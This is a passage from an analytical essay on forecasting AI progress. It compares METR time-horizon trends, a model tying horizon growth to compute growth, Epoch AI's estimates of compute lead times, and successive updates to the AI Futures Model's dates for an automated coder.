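With *P* = 2%, the AI has an even chance of completing a task with 34 subtasks, and with *P* = 1%, a task with 69. Doubling the time horizon therefore means halving the fraction of subtasks that the AI can't do.

On the data-based account, the fraction of subtasks an AI fails shrinks because the AI has seen more examples of similar subtasks. Developers have increased training data roughly exponentially, so if the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, time horizons grow exponentially. On this account, reinforcement learning lets developers turn compute into practice data once they run short of useful internet text.

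This account also implies that growth in time horizons will slow. Suppose practice data and time horizons both grow tenfold a year, so that horizon is proportional to data. If data then grow only as fast as training compute, at fourfold a year, the horizon's doubling time rises to six months. If developers can no longer buy many more chips and must rely on hardware improving 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time rises to more than 20 months. These figures assume that practice keeps yielding the same benefit, which nobody has established.

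The assumption of a constant failure rate is too simple. It implies that a model's 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, and Todd's figures for Opus 4.6 are 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. The account also does not explain how thinking for longer helps a model that has learned nothing new.

This view explains why models' judgment lags behind their coding, since reinforcement learning gives them little practice at work that a program can't check. Their judgment has still improved somewhat. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, a task on which every model was clearly below the bar a year earlier.

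### The forecast against the November 2026 measurement

METR's November update reported a 3.6-month doubling time and a work-week (40-hour) horizon, so Greenblatt's forecast of a 170-day doubling time was too slow. Starting from GPT-5's original score, that forecast implies a horizon of about 16 hours by the date of the update, or 24 hours starting from the longer horizon that METR's revised suite gave GPT-5. The boost has also been larger than the August 2025 argument allowed, since a 40-hour horizon is about a year and a half ahead of METR's original trend line, rather than the predicted less than a year.

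The forecast in *METR Time Horizons* is harder to test, because it allowed growth to slow gradually. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025, three possible paths give these horizons:

| Path | November 2026 | June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time stays at 3.5 months | 54 hours | 215 hours |
| Doubling time rises gradually to 7 months over the first year | 30 hours | 59 hours |
| Doubling time returns to 7 months at once | 16 hours | 33 hours |

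The measured time horizon of 40 hours is evidence against an immediate return to the old pace. It is about midway between the other two paths, and both are within METR's usual error of a factor of two.

The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't support the predicted slowdown, but it can't rule out one that began in 2026, because so recent a change would barely affect an average over several years. If the doubling time was 3.5 months through 2024 and 2025 and then rose on the forecast's schedule, the average from January 2024 to November 2026 would be 3.8 months.

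Other causes could keep the curve steep while the boost fades. Todd suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos may have used an unusually large increase in training compute, which the company could not repeat every few months. Boosts can also reach developers at different times. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If Anthropic's speedup is the same reinforcement learning boost arriving later, the industry's leading models could stay on a steep trend for longer than either company's models do.

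METR favours a different explanation for Anthropic's current acceleration, guessing that AI assistance causes perhaps 80% of it, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, when reinforcement learning was already scaling up. So AI assistance may have replaced the boost from reinforcement learning just as it ran out. If the underlying doubling time had returned to seven months and AI assistance doubled the speed of all AI progress, METR would measure a doubling time of 3.5 months.

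By June 2027, the fast path and the gradual slowdown differ by almost a factor of four, enough for METR's measurements to distinguish them. A horizon near 60 hours would support the forecast, while one near 215 hours would refute its prediction that growth slows, but not its claim that reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost. Testing that claim requires data on how much compute developers use for reinforcement learning and how much their models still gain from each increase, which developers rarely publish.

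## A model that ties time horizon growth to compute growth

Outsiders can't tell how much of the recent growth in time horizons came from compute, but they can estimate the effect of a chip shortage if they make an assumption about where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments and that compute limits experiments. Under these assumptions, if a developer can't buy many more chips, its training runs stop growing and its researchers also find improvements more slowly.

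### Two equations and a steady state

The first equation is the one behind the growth identity: the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, so *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*). The second describes how algorithmic efficiency *A* improves:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is experimental compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Economists use the same equation for the growth of ideas in a whole economy. Dividing both sides by *A* makes it easier to read:

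growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

More experimental compute (*E*) speeds up algorithmic progress by an amount that depends on λ. If λ = 1, doubling *E* doubles the pace. Past progress slows further progress because it makes new ideas harder to find, and β (unrelated to the β in METR's success curve) determines how quickly this happens. If λ and β are both 1, a developer whose algorithms are twice as efficient needs twice the experimental compute to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

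These two effects settle into a balance. If *E*^λ grows faster than *A*^β, algorithmic progress accelerates, which makes *A*^β grow faster until it catches up. If *A*^β is growing faster, progress slows. The pace holds steady only when both grow at the same rate, which happens when

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

In this steady state, algorithms improve at a constant rate only while experimental compute keeps growing. If a developer's experimental compute stopped growing, its rate of algorithmic progress would fall towards zero, however much compute it had.

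Whitfill and colleagues say that half of any gap between the actual pace of algorithmic progress and its steady state closes within months, so they ignore the delay. With λ = 1, half the gap closes in six months if experimental compute grows fourfold a year, but in a year if growth has fallen to twofold. Algorithmic progress would therefore keep some of its earlier pace for a while after a chip shortage slowed compute growth.

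The last step is to put the steady state into the growth identity. If training and experimental compute both grow in line with a developer's total research and development (R&D) compute, then

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ/β represents the better algorithms that larger experiments make possible. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the elasticity ε is constant, because time horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The growth rate of compute is then multiplied by a fixed number, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth.

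They estimate ε at 0.454 and, from earlier work on OpenAI, λ/β at about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles twice and algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.9 times, so the time horizon doubles 0.454 × 3.9 = 1.77 times a year, or every 6.8 months. If compute grows only twofold a year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months. In the earlier example, where algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of compute growth, the same slowdown lengthened the doubling time from 7 months to only 9.7 months.

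The software share drops out of the forecast altogether. To project the time horizon, one needs only the ratio of its past growth to the past growth of compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The projection would be the same whether software supplied a third or three quarters of past progress, because in the model the contributions from software and compute slow down together.

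That convenience comes entirely from the second equation. We can't infer that one quantity drove another just because both grew steadily over the same seven years, and many other things at AI companies also grew steadily in that period. For instance, OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, so a forecaster who believed that staff were the scarce input could project from the ratio of horizon growth to staff growth.

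### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whether the elasticity is constant is easier to check. If it is, *F* is a power law, and models with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line in a plot of log time horizon against log training compute. Models with better algorithms should fall on a higher line with the same slope.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are suitable because each family has several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. The researchers ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They fitted the resulting 30 data points with a single slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels (R² = 0.906).

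The points levelled off somewhat at the top. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same body of text, so the amount of data per parameter fell as the models grew. Frontier developers have probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same predicted loss, which raised the R² to 0.949. A curve with a declining elasticity fit even better, with an R² of 0.972.

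This is decent evidence for something close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the paper does not call it decisive. But it is evidence only about the first equation. Algorithms are fixed within each family, so the test can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. The assumption that it does turns a moderate slowdown into a severe one.

Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt the constant elasticity too. OpenAI's models crossed most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes between GPT-4 and o3. If horizons are unusually easy to lengthen in that range, added compute lengthened them more during that period than it normally does, and a projection from the 2018–2025 average would be too optimistic about longer tasks.

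### The inferred rate of algorithmic progress

Given an elasticity, one can also solve the growth identity for the growth rate of effective compute. A time horizon that doubles every seven months and an elasticity of 0.454 require effective compute to grow 13.7-fold a year. Any of that growth that did not come from training compute must have come from algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues get a growth rate of 1.265 in natural-log units, or about 3.5-fold a year, which implies that training compute grew about 3.9-fold. Their figure has an advantage over the pretraining estimate of 2.7-fold because it includes gains from reinforcement learning and other later training.

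The 95% interval is wide, however, running from 0.667 to 3.614 in log units, or roughly 2-fold to 37-fold a year. With training compute growing 3.9-fold, the software share could be from 33% to 73%. Nearly every published estimate falls inside that interval, so the close match the paper notes between its central figure and the older one is only weak confirmation. The calculation also relies on outside estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says have typically been too high for Claude models.

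### The projection from OpenAI's spending plans

To turn the ratio into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute since 2018, partly from its tax filings. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how intensively it used them. For future years, they used OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and held growth at the 2029–2030 rate after that. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep growing at its historical rate.

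Under these plans, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, a one-month horizon comes seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delays differ so much because a milestone reached before the slowdown is not delayed, while every doubling after it takes longer. In the published figures, a one-week horizon comes two years late and a one-month horizon four years late. About two doublings separate them, so each adds about a year of delay. Going from 50% to 80% success on month-long tasks adds three more years, and takes another 2 to 2.6 doublings if 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. These figures imply that the horizon doubles roughly every 19 to 25 months after the slowdown. That corresponds to compute growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year, about what better chips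 alone might deliver on a nearly flat budget.

Diminishing returns lengthen the delays. When the researchers let the elasticity fall as compute grows, as the curved fit to Llama and Qwen suggests, the one-week horizon came seven years late instead of two. Each milestone then needs more compute, so more of the growth has to happen during the slowdown. If returns instead increase, the main projection overstates the delay. Someone who accepts inherent superexponentiality should therefore expect a compute slowdown to delay the one-month horizon by much less than four years.

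### Why compute growth might slow anyway

A company's spending plans can change within a year, but Epoch AI gives a reason to expect slower growth whatever the plans are. Larger projects take longer to build. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Beyond that it needs new buildings and power plants, and eventually new chip factories:

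| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

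Longer lead times would matter less if investors were willing to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next, so each decision has to wait until the previous project is finished.

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The delay reaches five years because the longer waits accumulate from one round of investment to the next. The one-year figure is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase as its central estimate and considers four plausible. xAI also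 built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal.

Spending that rises from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years grows 1.5-fold a year. If each dollar also buys 1.5 times as much computation every year, R&D compute grows 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so on their model the horizon would double about every ten months instead of every seven. This slowdown is much milder than the one in OpenAI's own plans.

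Developers could also keep the slowdown from affecting training runs for a while. Epoch AI points out that longer lead times limit a company's total stock of compute, but that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if they took a larger share of it. Suppose training starts at a tenth of R&D compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their version with diminishing returns. If total R&D compute grows 2.3-fold a year and training runs grow fivefold, training's share rises to 22% after one year and 48% after two. A third such year is impossible because training would need more than the total.

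Experimental compute grows only 2-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, so algorithmic progress slows, but the larger training runs make up for most of that. The time horizon would double every 7.2 months in the first year and every 8.1 months in the second, compared with every 10 months if the shares stayed fixed. The trend on METR's chart would change very little until the share ran out.

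### Measured horizons since the forecast

Under OpenAI's plans, the slowdown comes in about 2028, so the projected path up to now is almost the same as the old seven-month trend. Actual progress has been much faster. Cotra calculated that the old trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but according to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already reached about a work week in November.

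The forecast's largest miss was on the one-week milestone, which models reached in 2026. METR's original trend line passes a 40-hour horizon in about spring 2028. A two-year delay moves that to 2030, and the seven-year delay under diminishing returns moves it to 2035.

The model produces the 3.6-month doubling time that METR now reports only if R&D compute grows about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about a third of that. So either the elasticity has risen or something outside the two equations has been lengthening horizons, such as the shift towards reinforcement learning or help from AI researchers.

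None of this tests whether horizon growth will slow when compute growth does, the prediction that distinguishes the model from a trend line. But the size of the predicted delay depends on how long time horizons get before 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success is now about two doublings away, and even if each doubling takes seven months, models would reach it around the start of 2028. Most of the four-year delay predicted for that milestone has therefore disappeared. If compute growth also continues to produce twice as much horizon growth as it did before 2025, each doubling after the slowdown would take 10 to 13 months instead of 19 to 25.

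The delay is much longer if one counts only real work. Naam compares an extrapolated METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, for the frontier on 1 September 2026, with OpenAI's figure for work inside the company. The extrapolation is 133 times higher, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. A one-month horizon is almost ten doublings from there. If each doubling takes seven months until 2028, seven or eight of them would fall after the slowdown begins. Each of those would take 12 to 18 months longer, delaying the milestone by roughly eight to eleven years. The effect of a chip shortage therefore depends heavily on which tasks a forecaster thinks the horizon should measure.

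### Adding research labour

The second equation has no term for researchers. Doubling the number of human researchers or adding a million AI researchers has no effect in the model unless experimental compute also grows. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and note that it rules out a software-only singularity. If AIs could speed up algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips, the model would stop being accurate once they began doing so.

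In an appendix they replace experimental compute with a mixture of compute and labour *L*:

research effort = *E*^(1−α) × *L*^α

For OpenAI, they take α to be about 0.67, so a 1% increase in labour adds about 0.67% to research effort and a 1% increase in experimental compute adds 0.33%. With this value, halving compute growth while staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year cuts time horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

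Labour makes little difference despite having two thirds of the weight in research, partly because researchers don't enlarge the final training run, which supplies much of the growth by itself, and partly because staff numbers have grown far more slowly than compute. By this calculation, staff growth accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in time horizons, and halving the remaining nine tenths removes 45% of the total.

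The small difference therefore reflects how slowly companies hire. It doesn't mean that the assumption about labour is harmless, as a version in which algorithmic progress depends on labour alone makes clear. The last row below uses the paper's inferred rates, 3.5-fold growth for algorithms and 3.9-fold for training compute:

| What algorithmic progress depends on | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
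|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 14 months | No further growth |
| Experimental compute and staff | 13 months | About 70 months |
| Labour only | 9 months | 14 to 15 months |

Whitfill and colleagues also suggest that a compute slowdown might come with a hiring slowdown, since the same investors pay for both. If labour growth fell in proportion, the full 50% would return. This link between compute and labour seems reasonable for human staff, but it is less obviously true of AI systems that do research, whose abilities can improve without new investment in hiring.

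Davidson argues that if compute were a strict bottleneck, faster growth in research labour would achieve very little while compute grew at its usual pace. In 2026, METR assessed how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Davidson interprets the assessment as showing that extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast, without any acceleration in compute. This interpretation contradicts the strict form of the second equation.

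The parameters from 2018–2025 are out of date whether or not AI labour caused the speedup. If it didn't, Davidson points out, the same research effort must have yielded more progress than before, so λ/β or the elasticity has risen. The evidence doesn't rule out a bottleneck that tightens later, which Davidson always found the most plausible version. Davidson adds that algorithms that help only at larger scales could also tie software progress to compute.

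### What AI researchers would change

In the labour version, AI researchers count towards *L*, and steady-state progress depends on how fast *L* grows. Suppose AI assistance triples a developer's effective research labour once and then stops improving. With the paper's parameters, algorithmic efficiency ends up 3^(0.67 × 0.95), or about two, times what it would have been. That lengthens the time horizon by only 37%, which is about three months of progress on the seven-month trend.

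If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, effective research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold every year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the time horizon growing as fast as before. No company can hire that fast, but the effective labour of AIs could plausibly grow at that rate for a few years as models improve and developers run more copies.

A software-only singularity needs a stronger condition, because the AIs must generate their own growth on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling research labour eventually makes algorithms 2^(0.67 × 0.95), or about 1.55, times as efficient, so doubling efficiency takes roughly three times the labour. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must therefore roughly triple effective AI labour. Progress slows down if the increase is smaller and accelerates if it is larger.

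Running twice as many copies on the same chips would not be enough, so the copies would also have to be better researchers. In 2026, Davidson found this link between capability and research labour much stronger than expected, because a moderate rise in capability scores brought a large increase in useful labour. He still thinks an intelligence explosion might or might not happen.

The threshold is sensitive to α, which nobody has measured at a company where AIs do much of the research. At α = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would have to multiply AI labour more than fourfold. The formula also lets labour replace experimental compute without limit, so enough AI researchers could always make up for a shortage of chips. In practice, AI researchers would need chips too, so a developer that runs more of them on a fixed stock has less compute left for experiments.

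## The AI Futures Model, which plots time horizon against effective compute

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 forecast with the AI Futures Model, in which AI coders and experiments do compete for chips. The model divides a developer's compute in fixed proportions among training runs, experiments and AI coders, and simulates how that compute and the human staff improve the developer's algorithms.

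The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. As in Cotra's forecast, the milestone arrives when effective compute reaches a required level, but the AI Futures Model estimates that level from METR's time horizons rather than from the brain. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, explains that the model uses time horizons only to set this level and could use biological anchors instead.

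The model therefore extrapolates a trend to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, and it simulates how much is available each year, with an explicit rate of software progress.

### From a doubling time to an arrival date

The calculation starts with the current doubling time of the time horizon, for which the forecasters' median in December was 5.5 months. The model converts this into the increase in effective compute needed for one doubling. If effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year (1.08 orders of magnitude), as in the earlier example, that increase is about threefold (0.49 orders of magnitude).

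The forecasters also choose the 80% time horizon that an AC needs and a factor *d* for how the cost changes from each doubling to the next. The total cost follows from the earlier formula for shrinking doublings, with the cost of the first doubling in place of its length in months. When *d* is 1, which is plain exponential growth, every doubling costs the same. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 30 minutes, close to GPT-5's 26. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thought in December that an AC would need a horizon of three work-years, while Lifland's figure was 125. If the first doubling costs 0.49 orders of magnitude, the requirements are:

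| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Orders of magnitude if *d* = 0.92 | Orders of magnitude if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 12.0 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 work-years | 13.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 125 work-years | 18.9 | 4.9 | 9.4 |

The arrival date is when simulated effective compute has grown by the required amount. If effective compute grew twelvefold every year, growing by 4.2 orders of magnitude would take 3.9 years. In the simulation, the growth rate varies because AI assistance speeds up research, while chip supplies and hiring eventually grow more slowly.

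These changes are the reason for measuring progress in effective compute instead of years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the example of Anthropic's research staff, which he says has been roughly tripling each year and couldn't keep doing so into the 2030s.

One commenter on the December post doubts that effective compute is a better horizontal axis than calendar time. In the commenter's data, calendar time fits the growth in transistors per chip up to 2010 slightly better than cumulative investment does. Another commenter cites a study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two predictors usually perform about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. Past data from periods of steady growth are therefore weak evidence about what happens when investment slows. But a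 reply in the same discussion suggests that if a collapse in investment would break the time horizon trend, a moderate slowdown in investment should presumably slow it.

### How much the cost of a doubling changes

The forecast depends heavily on the factor *d*. In December, Kokotajlo found that setting *d* so that growth is exponential, with everything else unchanged, moved the AC from 2029 to 2034. Halstead raised *d* from the website's default to 0.99, which keeps growth slightly superexponential, and got an AC date of January 2040. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months had almost the same effect. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing *d* alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

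The slowdown in inputs probably makes these delays longer. In the table, exponential growth adds 2.5 orders of magnitude to the effective compute needed for a three-year horizon. That takes 2.3 years if effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year, but 4.7 years if it adds only half as many orders of magnitude a year. The extra effective compute has to come after 2029, when the model's compute grows more slowly. Kwa approximates the model's compute growth as twofold a year in 2030, falling gradually to 1.25-fold in 2058.

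Lifland now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, up from 45% in the original AI 2027 forecast. He set *d* mainly by intuition about the difficulty of longer tasks, with a little weight on fitting past data. The interviewer asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and conclude that the time horizon becomes infinite in 2045. Lifland replied that forecasters can't avoid relying on intuition in this way until they find a trend that more people would extrapolate the same way.

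A commenter on the December post argues that *d* shouldn't affect the date as much as it does, because the arguments for superexponential growth concern how quickly METR's measure rises as AI improves and don't directly address how good an AI has to be to replace a company's coders. If the curve is steeper than forecasters thought, an AI with a three-year horizon may be less capable than they imagined when they chose three years. One of the developers replies that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace human coders.

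The objection still seems partly right, because the required horizon and the shape of the curve are hard to judge separately. Kokotajlo similarly accepts that anyone who switches to an exponential should perhaps also change the required horizon. In the example, an exponential curve with a required horizon of about one work-month needs the same 4.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute as *d* = 0.92 with a required horizon of three work-years. Someone who thinks a horizon of one work-month on METR's tasks is enough for an AC can therefore reject superexponential growth and still expect one just as soon.

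Kwa also doubts that a three-year horizon has a clear meaning. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with much less. METR has no tasks of that length, so the forecasters extrapolate to a hypothetical extension of its suite.

### How the model simulates software research

The simulation first estimates which coding tasks AIs can do at each level of effective compute, and combines human and AI work into a total amount of coding labour. This labour has diminishing returns, and by default quadrupling it only doubles the speed. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the developer can run. The model multiplies this number by "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, to get research effort.

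Algorithms then improve according to the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, with research effort in place of *E*^λ, and β again sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Unlike in the version that depends only on experimental compute, AI labour can speed up software progress in this version without extra chips. But Lifland recalls that even infinite coding labour would make this progress only about 15 times as fast, because the developer would still need compute for experiments and good ideas about which ones to run.

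Modelling software research explicitly made the group's forecast later. With median inputs, the superexponential version of the AI 2027 method predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to a smaller effect of AI assistance before the milestone, partly because the original method ignored diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for another year, and counting experimental compute as an input accounts for one more. About one year comes from updated parameters, mostly those for time horizons.

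The model does not simulate training data separately, but implicitly assumes that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would delay the AC a little. In December he put his own median at mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030, partly for this reason but mainly to allow for unknown mistakes.

### The assumed past rate of software progress

The developers converted METR's trend from calendar time to effective compute by simulating how effective compute would have grown if only humans had done the research, then matching that growth to the time horizon trend. The effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon therefore depends on how fast they think algorithms have been improving.

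Suppose training compute has grown fourfold a year and software efficiency either threefold or sixfold. With a 5.5-month doubling time, a requirement of three work-years and *d* = 0.92, the results are:

| | Software grew 3× a year | Software grew 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the next doubling | 0.49 orders of magnitude | 0.63 orders of magnitude |
| Total cost of a three-year horizon | 4.2 orders of magnitude | 5.4 orders of magnitude |
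| Wait if both inputs keep growing | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Wait if compute growth falls to 2× a year | 5.4 years | 5.0 years |
| Wait if AI doubles the pace of software progress | 2.7 years | 2.5 years |

Assuming a higher rate of software progress raises both the effective compute required and the speed at which effective compute grows, so the two effects cancel as long as past trends continue. Even if compute growth slows or AI speeds up research, the choice of rate moves the forecast date by five months at most, far less than *d* does. The choice matters more if software progress slows, because a forecaster who attributes more of the past growth to software must then expect a larger drop in future growth.

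The past rate of software progress also helps determine β. Lifland says that the simulation starts in about 2012 and that the developers estimate β from the historical trajectory. If research effort has tripled every year, threefold annual software progress implies a steady-state β of 1, while sixfold progress implies 0.61. A permanent doubling of research effort would eventually make algorithms twice as efficient in the first case and 3.1 times as efficient in the second. The assumed rate therefore affects both how much effective compute an AC needs and how much AI researchers can achieve later.

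In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected an error in the conversion. The human-only simulation left out the help that AIs were already giving researchers, so it underestimated how much effective compute had gone into recent doublings. The forecast then included that help, so its predicted date for the AC was too early. In the example with threefold software progress, if AIs have already made software progress 20% faster, the error makes the predicted date nearly four months too early.

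Kwa's simpler model avoids the conversion by making software progress a direct input. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Training compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, so the software share is 63%. As effective compute rises, AIs can do a growing fraction *f* of research tasks, and humans concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the labour on each remaining task by 1 / (1 − *f*). Kwa's median date for when AIs can do 99% of the work is in 2032, without superexponential growth in the time horizon.

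That is reassuring for anyone who distrusts *d*, but the simpler model's inputs are also weak. Kwa calls its parameters educated guesses and lists two key uncertainties, which are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the share of real tasks that AIs can do. The AI Futures Model uses time horizons to make that second link.

### The April 2026 update

By April, METR had released Time Horizon 1.1 and tested several new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) responded by shortening the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to reduce the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

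The new doubling time probably had much more influence on Kokotajlo's date than the new requirement. In the example with *d* = 0.92 and steady twelvefold growth, changing only the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the AC forward by about 13 months. Then reducing the requirement from three years to one brings it forward by only two more months, because the later doublings need so little additional effective compute.

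Part of this revision depends on why horizons had grown faster. If effective compute was still growing twelvefold a year, a four-month doubling time means that each doubling takes 0.36 orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of 0.49, and every later doubling takes less too. But if the expansion of reinforcement learning had temporarily sped up effective compute growth, each doubling would still take 0.49, and the old forecast would be about right once the boost ended. In December, Kokotajlo had favoured the temporary boost as an explanation, partly because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up. The April update reports that new models had continued the fast trend, which makes a brief boost less likely but doesn't identify the cause.

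### Coding uplift and revenue as alternatives

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree widely about how superexponential the trend should be. The update added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an AC needs.

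They prefer the method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The required level therefore matters far less than it does for an exponential time horizon, where requiring 125 work-years instead of three adds more than five doublings.

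Today's uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, an uplift of 1.04 today puts the AC in spring 2030, two years later than an uplift of 2 does.

The evidence for the growth rate is also weak. Uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's capability trend. Employees may exaggerate the benefit, though a constant bias would distort the growth rate less than the level. A bigger problem is that the earlier survey covered heavy users of Anthropic's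 coding tool and reported a median, while the later figure is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months partly reflects the views of other researchers who think uplift is growing more slowly.

The full model uses the current uplift and its doubling time to estimate how quickly AIs take over coding tasks as effective compute rises. It still needs an estimate of how fast effective compute is growing, so switching from time horizons to uplift doesn't remove the assumption about software progress. The switch does make the forecast less dependent on *d*, because uplift is expected to grow only somewhat superexponentially.

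The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue to a level that seems plausible for a company with an AC. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about tenfold a year at the index's recent pace. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a less direct guide to coding ability because it depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

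All three methods gave similar dates for the AC. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without first working out the results. Lifland, however, had seen the simple uplift model's output before choosing uplift parameters. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the methods differ only in how they set the requirement. They share one simulation of compute, labour and software research, so an error in its projected rate of software progress would affect all three.

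The forecasters then combined the methods and adjusted the results by judgment. Their medians for the AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had been roughly two years apart since before the April update, and Lifland agrees in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this lack of convergence is somewhat concerning. The AI Futures Project published its next update on 10 November.

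### Better algorithms need a training run

The August version also changes how software progress makes AI more capable. Previously, a better algorithm raised the leading AI's effective compute immediately. Now the simulated developer must first train a model with the new algorithm, which takes time and chips.

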